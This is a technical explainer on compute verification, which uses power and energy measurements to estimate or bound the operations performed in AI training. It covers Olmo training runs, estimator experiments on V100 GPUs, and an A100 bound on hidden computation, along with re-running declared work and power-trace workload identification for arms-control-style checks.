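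Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 18.7 billion tokens took 27,400 chip-hours and about 5.8 MWh. The run performed roughly 3.6×10²¹ operations at 5.8 pJ each, two and a half times the energy per operation of the main run. The capacity bound is 98×10²¹ operations, while the energy bound at the 16-bit quotient is 30×10²¹. Using the energy measurement therefore lowers the limit by more than two-thirds, but the lower limit is still eight times the true count.

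The chips generating the answers drew an estimated 600 W and used 41 MWh, but probably did very little arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if they generated as many tokens as the training chips processed, they used about 120 pJ/op. They may have generated more, since Ai2 did not necessarily train on every answer. But even with ten times as many tokens, they would have used about 12 pJ/op, five times as much as the main run. As with the B300 that Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested, much of the energy probably went to fetching the model's weights from memory.

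A verifier's meter also records the energy used for much more than the final training run. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the chip-hours used to build Olmo 3, not counting the generation of training data on another computer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the successor to Apertus, reports about 2 million chip-hours for the main training stages it recorded, out of 9 million allocated to the project. If operators declared only their final runs, most of the metered energy would be unexplained.

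### Estimating operations on two V100s

An estimate can be much closer to the true operation count than a bound if the verifier first measures how much energy similar work uses. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested this on two linked NVIDIA V100s, the generation before the A100. The researcher trained small language models on random tokens and tried to estimate the number of operations from outside the training program.

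The estimator used three readings. Each GPU's built-in sensor reported its power twice a second. NVIDIA's monitoring software reported how often the memory was active and how much data passed between the two GPUs. The formula subtracted the energy of everything other than arithmetic and divided the rest by an energy per operation:

estimated operations = (energy above idle − memory energy − interconnect energy − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

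The researcher estimated, rather than directly measured, the last four energy and power terms by fitting the formula to training jobs whose operation counts were known. These terms were the energy per operation, the overhead power, a fixed energy per byte for memory, and another for the interconnect.

The experiment started with 91 model configurations, which varied in width, depth, text length and other settings. The researcher dropped three that kept the GPUs active less than 80% of the time, considering them unlike serious training, and ran each of the other 88 ten times in FP16. The researcher then fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, and repeated the fit and test with 200 random splits.

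| Estimator | Median error on unseen configurations |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory and interconnect readings | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory readings | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three readings | 10.4% |

The simplest version of the formula was the most accurate. The memory reading gives only the share of time the memory is active, so converting it to bytes may have added more noise than information. The neural network was more accurate than the formula, perhaps because the relationship between the readings and the operation count is not linear. It used the readings, the ratios between them, and the length of the run.

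These are median errors, so half the estimates were worse, and the estimates for many configurations were off by more than 20%. The experiment also did not include an estimator based on running time alone. Every configuration ran for about the same time and kept the GPUs busy, so comparing against such an estimator would have helped show how much the power readings contributed.

An earlier study by the same researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with an NVIDIA GPU that draws at most 25 W. Each split used 14 of the 21 configurations for fitting and 7 for testing, and the mean error was 4.5%. The estimates were almost as likely to be too high as too low. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one test configuration was off by more than 10%. The study used only FP32, and its power reading covered the Jetson's processor as well as its GPU.

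### What the estimator was and was not counting

The true counts in both studies came from a software tool that records the size of every matrix multiplication in the training program. The estimator therefore predicts the number of operations in the algorithm, not the number the chips perform. If the chips do extra work in the same proportion in every job, the fitted energy per operation includes the energy for that work, and the estimate remains accurate.

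The power readings came from the V100s' built-in sensors, which a verifier who distrusts the chips could not use. The researcher's system also relied on the chips' own software to tell when each job began and ended. Still, power readings alone gave a good result, which is useful because a verifier could get a similar reading from a trusted meter without monitoring the chip's memory or its links to other chips.

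The unseen configurations were also quite similar to the ones used for fitting, with the same training program, the same two GPUs and the same number format. A data centre runs many kinds of program, often on thousands of chips exchanging data over a network. The experiment shows that power can predict operations within one family of workloads, where Baker and colleagues expected estimates to be accurate. It doesn't show how well an estimator fitted to one developer's training runs would work on another's.

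### An estimate and a bound on the same runs

The three Ai2 runs with measured energy allow a small test at full scale. Suppose a verifier knew the operations and energy of two of the runs, but only the energy of the third. It could estimate the third run's operations by averaging the energy per operation of the other two and dividing the third run's energy by that average. The table shows this estimate next to the limit from the 8-bit data-sheet quotient, in units of 10²³ operations.

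| Run | True count | Estimate from the other two runs | Error of the estimate | Limit at 8-bit quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | 2.2 | +21% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 | 3.7 | −19% | 26 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 10.6 | 10.6 | less than 1% | 69 |

The estimates are much closer to the actual operation counts than the limits are, even though they use only the energy and two earlier runs. This works because one organisation trained all three models on the same type of chip in 16-bit arithmetic, and lost a broadly similar share of the energy to waiting and moving data. But the estimate for the 13-billion-parameter model is nearly a fifth too low, so a verifier could not have used it as an upper limit.

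Runs by other developers can differ much more. Training for *Deep Ignorance* averaged 558 trillion operations per second per H100. If those chips drew no more than their rated 700 W, they used at most 1.25 pJ/op. Because this training was more efficient, a verifier who assumed 2.3 pJ/op, the average of the three Ai2 runs, would have counted at most 54% of the operations, even though the developers weren't hiding anything.

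An estimate can be wrong by a similar factor in the other direction. Walsh and colleagues list 7.2×10²³ operations and 1,022 MWh for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, or 5.1 pJ/op. The same verifier would have counted 2.2 times as many operations as the training required. Part of the difference comes from the energy figure because, as Morrison and colleagues note, Meta assumed its GPUs drew their full rated power throughout. An average of 650 W would still give 4.7 pJ/op, so most of the difference must come from the number of chip-hours the training took for its size.

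A verifier who knew more about a run, such as its utilisation, could correct for differences like these, but that information would have to come from the operator or the chip's own software. In the V100 experiment, when the researcher chose workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

A verifier could try to turn such an estimate into an upper limit by adding a safety margin. If the estimate can be 41% too low, the true count can be 1.7 times the estimate, so multiplying every estimate by 1.7 would cover the worst case in the experiment. But that margin covers only the workloads that one researcher with limited time thought to try. A government that wanted to hide a training run could spend far more effort finding a workload whose estimate is even further below the true count, and the verifier could not tell from past results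 how large the margin should be.

The energy bound avoids this problem because it holds whichever workload the operator chose. However, the limit is several times too high for ordinary training, where most of the energy goes to things other than arithmetic. To find out how much undeclared work could fit under the limit, the verifier needs the marginal energy per operation, which can't be determined from any of these training runs.

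## What a meter leaves open on an NVIDIA A100

Tom Kimpson, Emlyn Graham and Mauricio Baker studied how much undeclared work a power meter could miss. They measured the marginal energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100 and used it to calculate the hidden-compute bound, β. This is the most undeclared work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared number format.

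An A100 can perform 1.12×10¹⁸ FP16 operations in an hour. If the declared work is in FP16 and β is 0.5, the verifier cannot rule out another 0.56×10¹⁸ operations in that hour. β can be greater than 1, because undeclared work might run in INT8, which is twice as fast as FP16.

### What the verifier can rely on

The calculation assumes that the meter has no noise and that the operator cannot forge its readings. It also assumes that the operator ran the declared work in the declared format. The operator still controls the clock, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sits in memory, how the chip idles, and everything about the undeclared work.

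A power meter cannot confirm that declared work ran. An operator could skip a declared training run and use the energy for something else, and the reading might still match the declared run exactly. The verifier needs a separate check to rule this out, such as re-running random segments of the declared work on trusted chips. β covers only what the operator could add to the declared work.

### How much energy the operator can hide

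Even when the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, it doesn't know how much energy they should have used. It knows only that each declared operation costs between a lowest and a highest amount, and that the overhead energy lies within some range. The most that an honest operator could use is therefore

highest honest energy = highest declared cost × declared operations + highest overhead energy

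The verifier can raise an alarm only if the reading is above this level. A low reading is not suspicious, because undeclared work can only add energy.

An operator who wants to hide work will do the declared work with as little energy per operation and as little overhead as possible. Suppose the declared work is 100 trillion operations per second, each operation takes 1 to 2 pJ, and overhead is 60 to 100 W. An honest operator could draw up to 300 W, but a dishonest one could do the same work with 160 W and use the other 140 W for undeclared work. At 0.5 pJ per operation, that would support 280 trillion undeclared operations per second.

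Dividing the undeclared operations by the chip's capacity gives the energy limit:

energy limit = utilisation × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) / lowest undeclared cost + overhead range / (lowest undeclared cost × peak rate)

Utilisation here is the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format, and the overhead range is in watts.

The undeclared work also has to fit into the time available. Declared work at 40% utilisation occupies the chip for at least 40% of the time, which leaves at most 60% for anything else. This gives the capacity limit:

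capacity limit = (1 − utilisation) × peak rate of undeclared format / peak rate of declared format

An A100's peak rate for INT8 operations is twice its peak rate for FP16. If declared FP16 work takes up half of an hour, the operator can use the other half for undeclared INT8 work and do as many INT8 operations as the chip could do in FP16 in a whole hour.

β is the smaller of the energy limit and the capacity limit. Declaring more work raises the energy limit, because the energy used by that work is uncertain and the operator can hide more undeclared work within that uncertainty. It also lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less time for undeclared work. An operator who declares very little has plenty of time but almost no spare energy. If the operator declares full utilisation, β is zero because no time is left, even though there is plenty of spare energy.

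The operator chooses how much to declare, so the verifier has to assume the worst case. This is the utilisation at which the two limits are equal. Below it, the operator could hide more by declaring more work, and above it, by declaring less. Write s for the difference between the declared costs divided by the undeclared cost, b for the overhead term, and R for the ratio of peak rates. Setting s × utilisation + b equal to R × (1 − utilisation) gives

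worst-case utilisation = (R − b) / (s + R)

worst-case β = R × (s + b) / (s + R)

If b is larger than R, overhead alone gives the operator more energy than it has time to use. The worst case is then a chip declared idle, and β equals R.

### What an operation costs

To find the range of declared energies per operation, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 repeatedly multiply pairs of 2,048-by-2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds at a time. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion. They divided the energy used by the number of operations, so each result is an average that includes a share of the overhead.

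The researchers tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six patterns of values. Multiplying zeros in INT8 used the least energy, at 0.786 pJ/op, and FP32 with values chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most, at 19.5 pJ/op. To separate the factors, the researchers varied one at a time while holding the other two fixed, and took the median ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation across all such comparisons.

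| Factor | Highest cost / lowest cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 | Measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 | Assumed |

The measured factors multiply to about 26, close to the 25-fold range between the combinations that use the least and most energy. This suggests that the factors act almost independently.

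The number format has such a large effect partly because FP32 runs on the A100's general-purpose units, at a sixteenth of the FP16 peak. An overhead of 60 to 100 W adds 3 to 5 pJ to each operation at that rate, but only 0.2 to 0.3 pJ at the FP16 peak.

Input values affect energy use because they determine how many bits switch. With zeros, the input bits never change, and with random 16-bit numbers, about half of them change from one number to the next. The pattern designed to use the most energy changes every bit each time, twice as many as random numbers do, but it used about the same amount of energy. Changes at the inputs don't fully determine how much switches inside the matrix units, and the runs with the most energy-intensive values also reached the card's power limit, which held their power down.

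In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar effect on A100s using 64-bit arithmetic. The chip drew about 239 W when every entry in a matrix had the same value. With random entries it drew about 398 W and ran 4% slower. That works out to 12.3 pJ per operation for identical entries and 21.4 pJ for random ones, a factor of 1.7. Their other tests showed that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. The chip drew as much power with a matrix that was half zeros as with a fully random one if the zeros were spread evenly among the random numbers.

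In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also varied the values in the matrices without changing the size. According to the review of this evidence in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), power on an A100 changed by almost 40% while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. A verifier therefore could not tell from the running time whether the operator had used values that need little energy.

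Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation differed by a factor of only 1.04 between matrices that stayed in the chip's 40 MB cache and matrices that the chip had to fetch from main memory each time. The effect is small because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching would add only 0.04 pJ to each operation at this matrix size, which is 2–4% of the energy of an FP16 operation and consistent with the measurement. The effect would be much larger for work that does less arithmetic on each number, such as generating text for a single user.

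For FP16 alone, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ/op. β uses this range because the verifier is assumed to have checked the number format. Nearly all of the variation within it comes from the values being processed.

### How much an idle chip draws

The overhead range comes from an experiment in which Kimpson and colleagues measured the chip's power in five idle states, five times each. Power was lowest, at 62.9 W, before any program had opened a connection to the chip, and highest, at 96.2 W, immediately after a heavy computation. It then settled to 76.5 W over the next four measurements.

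They widened the range of idle power by 5% at each end to allow for meter error, which gave 59.8 to 101.0 W. About 33 W of this 41.2 W range is real variation between idle states, and the other 8 W allows for meter error. Using the median of each state instead of the single highest and lowest readings would have reduced the range to 23.9 W. They kept the wider range because an operator could leave the chip in any of these states, and the meter doesn't show which one.

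### Isolating the cost of one more operation

The lowest undeclared cost has to be a marginal cost. To measure it, Kimpson and colleagues used a window of exactly ten seconds. The chip first did a fixed amount of FP16 work, which took about three seconds. It then did some number of extra matrix multiplications and idled for the rest of the window. The total energy was

energy = energy of fixed work + energy of extra work + idle power × remaining time

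An extra multiplication adds its own energy but shortens the idle time. The total therefore rises by only

marginal energy = energy of one multiplication − idle power × its duration

Suppose the chip runs FP16 work for one more second, performing 200 trillion operations and using 230 joules. If it would otherwise have idled at 76 W, the extra work added 154 joules, or 0.77 pJ/op. Dividing the full 230 joules by the number of operations would give 1.15 pJ/op. If the measurement window were not fixed, each extra operation would also lengthen the measurement, and its energy would include the overhead for that extra time.

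The experiment tested six amounts of extra work, from none to 48% of the window, five times each in random order. All the extra multiplications were on zeros, the operator's lowest-energy option. Energy rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for INT8 and 0.77 pJ for FP16. At zero extra work, each fitted line was within 0.02% of the energy measured in windows without any.

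The bound uses the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ/op, so the verifier is less likely to underestimate how much computation the chip could have performed.

### β for an A100

For declared FP16 work and undeclared INT8 work, the inputs are now all known:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 / 159 = 0.26

R = 624 / 312 = 2

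The worst-case utilisation is (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2), or 42%. At that utilisation, the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − 0.42), so β is 1.16. The table shows how β varies with utilisation.

| Utilisation by declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

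At 42% utilisation, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations per second. The energy used per declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 pJ, which leaves 143 W that the operator could use for undeclared work, and the overhead range leaves another 41 W. At 0.51 pJ/op, the combined 184 W supports 361 trillion INT8 operations per second. In an hour, the operator could do 0.47×10¹⁸ declared operations and up to 1.30×10¹⁸ undeclared ones without using more energy than the declared operations alone might have used.

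The declared energy figures are averages that already include some overhead, and the formula also allows for overhead separately. The overhead is still counted only once, because the formula uses only the difference between the two declared figures, and any share of overhead that is the same in both cancels out.

The result depends heavily on the verifier having checked the declared format. Without that check, the declared energy per operation could be anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, and the same formula gives a β of 1.91. The meter would then be almost useless, because a verifier without one would have to allow for a β of 2.

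β also depends on the peak rates. Kimpson and colleagues used the published ones, although the fastest rates they reached in their own tests were 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 308 trillion in INT8. With those rates, β falls to 0.91. The fall in undeclared operations is larger than this suggests, from 361 to 224 trillion per second, because β is then a fraction of a smaller capacity. But an operator with better software might get closer to the published peaks, so the higher figure is the safer one.

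Faster formats would raise β. The A100's 4-bit integer mode has twice the INT8 peak, and NVIDIA (2020) lists a single-bit mode with a peak of 4,992 trillion operations per second, eight times the INT8 peak. If undeclared work ran in 4-bit integers at the same 0.51 pJ/op as INT8, β would be 1.56. If it used half as much energy per operation, β would be 2.32. A verifier who counts all operations equally therefore has to include these formats.

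The formula combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy undeclared work, and a real chip may not be able to achieve all three at once. But these worst-case assumptions explain only part of the bound's looseness, because a test on another A100 confirmed that undeclared work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity can go unnoticed.

### A chip declared idle and a chip at full power

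If the operator declares that a chip did nothing, the only energy available for hidden computation comes from the range of possible overhead, and β is 0.26. An honest idle chip might draw up to 101.0 W, so a dishonest operator could keep the overhead to 59.8 W and use the other 41.2 W to do 81 trillion INT8 operations per second. The chip could average that rate by running at its peak 13% of the time.

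For a chip declared idle for a whole hour, this is probably too generous. The highest idle reading came just after heavy work and fell by about 20 W within a few measurements, so a chip that was really idle would not stay at that level for long. With the median-based range of 23.9 W, β would be 0.15. But Chowdhury and colleagues reported idle A100s drawing as little as 40 W. If an operator could get the overhead that low, the range would be 61 W and β 0.38.

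At the other extreme, a high enough reading tells the verifier nothing that a clock would not. Leaving declarations aside, the energy bound on all the work a chip did is its power minus 59.8 W, divided by 0.51 pJ/op:

| Average power (W) | Energy bound (trillion INT8 operations per second) | Share of published INT8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 13% |
| 200 | 275 | 44% |
| 300 | 471 | 75% |
| 378 | 624 | 100% |
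| 400 | 667 | 107% |

Above about 380 W, the energy bound exceeds the A100's peak INT8 throughput, so the meter doesn't tighten the limit already set by that peak. If the verifier knew that all the work was in FP16, it could use the FP16 energy floor of 0.76 pJ/op, but the peak throughput would also be lower. The meter would then stop helping at about 297 W.

Large training runs tend to be close to this point. Olmo 3's chips averaged 93% of their rated power. An A100 at that level would draw about 371 W, and the meter would lower the limit by only about 2%.

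### Why the data sheet doesn't give a safe floor

The A100's data sheet implies an energy use of 1.28 pJ/op. This is plausible for ordinary work because it falls within the measured range for average FP16 energy use, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ/op, but it is about 70% above the marginal floor of 0.76 pJ/op.

An A100 that drew 200 W while multiplying zeros in FP16, at an average of 1.10 pJ/op, would perform 182 trillion operations per second. A verifier who divided 200 W by 1.28 pJ would conclude that the chip could perform at most 156 trillion per second, which is 14% too low. If the verifier first subtracted 59.8 W of overhead, the calculated limit would be 110 trillion per second, which is 40% too low.

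The error arises partly because the quotient includes overhead, and partly because it divides a limit on power by a limit on speed, which the chip need not reach at the same time. At 1.10 pJ/op, running at the full FP16 peak would take 343 W, well below the rated power. At 2.19 pJ/op it would take 683 W, which the card cannot draw, so the chip has to run slower. The data sheet does not give the energy used at the peak rate.

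NVIDIA's own figures show how arbitrary the quotient is. The company also sells the A100 as a plug-in card with the same published peaks but a maximum power of 250 W. The card's quotient is 0.80 pJ/op in FP16 and 0.40 pJ/op in INT8, compared with 1.28 and 0.64 for the 400 W version. If the card's operations used as much energy as those Kimpson and colleagues measured, it could not sustain its published peak. Even when multiplying zeros, it could perform only 227 trillion FP16 operations per second at 250 W.

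For INT8, the plug-in card's quotient happens to be below the measured floor of 0.51 pJ/op, so it would give a valid bound. The 400 W version's quotient is 0.64 pJ/op, which is too high to give one. Using it instead of the floor would lower β from 1.16 to 1.03, and the verifier would overlook about 0.14×10¹⁸ possible operations an hour on each chip. A verifier can't tell from the data sheets which quotient is safe, so it has to measure the marginal energy per operation.

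### What could change these figures

The study is a preprint and covers only one GPU model. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated the main energy measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, so differences between A100s seem small. Differences between GPU models could be much larger. On NVIDIA's Rubin, the published NVFP4 peak is almost nine times the FP16 peak, so the capacity limit would be far looser than on the A100, where the study used a ratio of 2.

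The energy figures came from the chip's built-in sensor. NVIDIA does not state the accuracy of the A100's energy counter, so the 5% tolerance comes from the documentation for much older GPUs. Yang and colleagues found that the A100's power readings cover only a quarter of the running time, but it is not clear whether the energy counter has the same gap.

A steady percentage error in the sensor would have little effect on β, which depends only on ratios between measured energies. If the sensor read 5% too high, all of those energies, including the overhead range, would be too high by the same proportion. The error would matter if the verifier combined the floor with readings from a separate meter. The true INT8 floor would be 0.49 pJ/op rather than the measured 0.51, so the energy bound would be about 5% too low. A meter on the power supply would also register conversion losses and cooling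 that the chip's sensor misses, which would widen the overhead range and raise β.

A more serious gap is that the researchers could not control the clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, the top of the A100's range, during the energy measurements. The A100's 108 processors each have four matrix units, and according to NVIDIA (2020) each unit does 256 multiply-adds per clock cycle. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that is 312 trillion operations per second at 1,410 MHz, which matches the published FP16 peak.

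An operator has no such restriction. Changing a GPU's clock or power limit usually requires administrator rights, which the owner of the machine has (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, *Going green*, 2022). The A100's clock goes down to 210 MHz, so most of the settings missing from the experiment are slower ones, where the voltage is lower and an operation probably uses less energy.

The true floor may therefore be below 0.51 pJ/op. If the assumed factor of 1.5 for voltage came entirely from settings below those in the experiment, the floor for undeclared work would be 0.34 pJ/op, the most efficient declared work would use about 0.73 pJ/op, and β would be about 1.49. This probably overstates the effect, because a chip with a slow clock can't reach its peak rate, but the estimates still depend heavily on the voltage factor, which nobody measured here.

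The top of the declared range, 2.19 pJ/op, may also be too low for real training. It was measured on a chip that was multiplying matrices without interruption, whereas training includes waiting and communication. Over its main training run, Olmo 3's chips averaged 28% of their peak rate while drawing 93% of their rated power. An A100 that did the same would draw 371 W, but the formula's maximum for an honest operator at that utilisation is only about 294 W, so the verifier would wrongly accuse the operator of hiding computation. Raising the top of the range to about 3.1 pJ/op would prevent the false alarm but worsen β to 1.4.

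The floor of 0.51 pJ/op makes β too high because it comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Useful undeclared work would normally use more energy per operation, so less of it would fit under the same reading.

However, the verifier cannot assume a much higher floor just by excluding zeros. The 64-bit tests by Bhalachandra and colleagues showed that ordinary numbers also take little energy if they rarely change from one operation to the next. An operator might be able to rearrange real data so that similar values follow each other, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. A verifier who can justify a higher floor for useful work, or check more about the declared work, can lower β considerably.

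## What further checks do to the A100 bound

The β of 1.16 applies when the verifier has a meter and has confirmed the format of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how far β falls as the verifier learns more about the chip or assumes more about the operator. Three inputs to the formula can change: the range of energy a declared operation might use, the lowest energy of an undeclared operation, and the range of possible overhead.

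Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it. A capability is something the verifier can measure or check, while an assumption is something it has to believe about the operator.

| What the verifier adds | Input that changes | Capability or assumption | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the declared format | Declared operations use 1.10–2.19 pJ | Capability | 1.16 |
| Observation of the clock and data location | Declared range narrows | Capability, not yet available | Not calculated |
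| Re-running of the declared work | Declared range shrinks from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ wide | Capability, if the clock is known | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles two measured transformer blocks | Lowest undeclared cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ/op | Assumption | 0.071 |
| The chip is busy throughout | Overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 W | Assumption | 0.059 |
| Direct reading of overhead | Overhead range shrinks to about 8.5 W | Capability, needs a trusted sensor on site | 0.030 |

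The undeclared work in each hour could equal 70 minutes of FP16 work at the chip's peak rate if β is 1.16, or three and a half minutes if β is 0.059.

### Re-running the declared work

Kimpson and colleagues compared two ten-second runs in the test where undeclared work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity went unnoticed. Both runs did about 6.7×10¹⁴ declared FP16 operations, but the honest run used values that took 1.84 pJ per operation, while the cheating run used values that took 0.82 pJ. This saved about 690 joules, enough for 1.3×10¹⁵ undeclared INT8 operations. The cheating run's total energy stayed within the honest run's normal variation, so it raised no alarm.

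A verifier that re-ran the declared work with the same data on its own A100 would have caught this. It would have found that each declared operation needed only 0.82 pJ, which leaves the other 690 joules unexplained.

Re-running replaces the declared range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ/op with one measured value. The remaining uncertainty is how closely the verifier's chip matches the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ/op. Dividing this by the floor of 0.51 pJ/op gives 0.10, and the overhead term is still 0.26, so

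β = 2 × (0.10 + 0.26) / (0.10 + 2) = 0.34

β depends heavily on the gap in energy per operation between the verifier's chips and the chips being checked. The 2–3% differences found between A100s amount to about 0.02 to 0.04 pJ/op, which gives a β of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips and the gap was 0.2 pJ/op, β would be 0.54. Nobody measured that larger gap, and differences in firmware and cooling could also affect it. Even with no gap, β would be 0.26, because re-running the work doesn't narrow the overhead range.

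If the verifier replays a short segment of a real training run on a few chips, the replay won't reproduce the delays of a run on thousands, and the gap could be much larger than 0.05 pJ/op.

### How rival states could re-run the same work

The verifier needs the operator's code, data and model weights to re-run the work, and the operator will want to keep these secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to re-run the work without the data leaving the operator's site.

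Network taps on the links into and out of a group of servers compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but doesn't reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing environment at the site. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check.

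Inside the environment, each side uses its own trusted hardware to re-run the work and compare the result with what the operator declared. The heavy arithmetic can run on ordinary AI chips that neither side fully trusts. These chips receive the inputs but not the declared result, so they can't copy it. A small trusted device compares the two results, and nothing leaves the environment unless both sides' hardware agrees.

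This design checks that the declared work ran, which is an assumption behind β. To lower β as well, the verifier would have to meter the chips that re-run the work, and those chips would have to be the same model as the operator's.

### Why the verifier has to know the clock

The figure of 0.34 holds only if the verifier knows the clock frequency at which the operator ran the declared work. Otherwise, the calculation must again include the assumed factor of 1.5 for voltage.

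Suppose the declared work uses 2.19 pJ/op when the verifier re-runs it at a high clock speed. An operator who ran it at a low clock speed might have used only 1.46 pJ/op. The declared range is then 0.73 pJ/op wide instead of 0.05, and β is 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues likewise put β near 1 in this case, so re-running the work adds little beyond checking its format. If the low clock speed also reduced the minimum energy for undeclared work by the same factor, to 0.34 pJ/op, β would be about 1.2.

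Kimpson and colleagues list three ways to establish the chip's clock speed. The chip could report its speed in a form the verifier can authenticate, the data centre could lock its clocks at an agreed speed, or an external sensor could pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A circuit that switches at a given frequency radiates at that frequency and its multiples, so an antenna beside the rack might detect it. The verifier could then look up the corresponding voltage in the hardware's table, provided the operator hasn't altered the table. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods can be deployed today.

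They give no β for observing the clock alone because they did not measure its effect. The measurements behind the figure of 1.16 all came from a chip near its top clock speed, so that figure already leaves out most of the variation that observing the clock would remove.

Observing the clock speed would also make the energy floor more reliable, because the verifier could use a floor measured at that speed instead of allowing for the lowest voltage the chip can reach.

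### Assuming that hidden work is useful

Re-running declared work reduces the uncertainty about it but doesn't show how much energy an undeclared operation uses. The floor of 0.51 pJ/op comes from multiplying zeros, which no one would have reason to hide, so Kimpson and colleagues measured a more realistic case.

One further check used a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted to INT8 and run on real text. The layer, or transformer block, does its matrix multiplications in INT8 and its attention calculation in FP16. The check measured the block's marginal energy in the same way as for the zeros. Two versions of the block, with different shares of attention, used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ/op. The lower end of the confidence interval for the first is 2.53 pJ/op, about five times the floor for zeros. The same spare energy therefore supports only about a fifth as many undeclared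 operations, and β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

This is the largest proportional fall in the sequence, and it depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding. Kimpson and colleagues present the block as an example of useful work and do not claim that all useful work uses at least as much energy. Their other measurements suggest that some useful work uses less. Large FP16 matrix multiplications used at most 2.19 pJ/op, even with a share of the overhead included. INT8 operations on zeros averaged 0.786 pJ/op. Changing the values nearly doubled energy use, so ordinary numbers would average about 1.5 pJ/op, or roughly 1.2 pJ/op without overhead.

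The transformer block probably uses more energy per operation than this because it also rescales numbers and moves data, which takes energy but adds few operations to the count. An operator could reduce the energy per operation by writing more efficient software or choosing a model with larger matrix multiplications. If useful undeclared work used 1.2 pJ/op, β would be 0.15, about twice the value the block implies.

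A verifier could instead assume that the undeclared work is in FP16, which is plausible if the operator is training a large model on A100s. This raises the floor only to 0.76 pJ/op, but it also removes the advantage of INT8's doubled peak rate. As a result, β falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-running and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it. The verifier has to choose between the FP16 and transformer-block assumptions because each gives a different value for the energy of an undeclared operation.

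### Narrowing the overhead

A chip that is busy with declared work can't be in the unconnected state that gave the lowest overhead reading. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recalculated the overhead range using only the 15 of the 25 idle readings taken with a program and its data already loaded. After the allowance for meter error, this raises the lower end from 59.8 to 69.7 W and leaves the upper end at 101.0 W. β falls from 0.071 to 0.059.

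The restriction is reasonable for a chip that works throughout the period but doesn't apply to one the operator declares idle. Without re-running or the transformer-block assumption, it lowers β only from 1.16 to 1.12, because most of the operator's spare energy comes from the uncertainty about declared work.

Once β reaches 0.059, overhead accounts for 0.040 of it. If a trusted on-site sensor could measure the overhead directly, only the sensor's error of about 8.5 W would remain, and β would be 0.030.

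A verifier who rejected both assumptions about the operator could still use an observed clock, re-running and a direct reading of overhead. With the floor back at 0.51 pJ/op, the same formula then gives a β of 0.14. This is almost five times as high as 0.030, but it doesn't depend on guessing what the operator wants to hide.

### What the shape of the power trace adds

β uses only the total energy. A record of how power varied over time could tighten the bound, because a real chip can change its power and clock speed only so fast, and the operator may have committed to a schedule. Kimpson and colleagues expect a verifier who modelled these limits to learn more than the total reveals, but they did not calculate how much.

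The variations also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, running trained models, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their classifier told the three groups apart with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen.

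Training stands out from running a finished model mainly because only training has a step that updates the model's weights. The chip spends most of that step moving data to and from memory, so its power dips briefly.

A classifier like this needs examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a check that needs only recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different from them. On an H200 running a small language model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In both studies, most attempts to disguise training failed, but some lowered a classifier's detection rate considerably.

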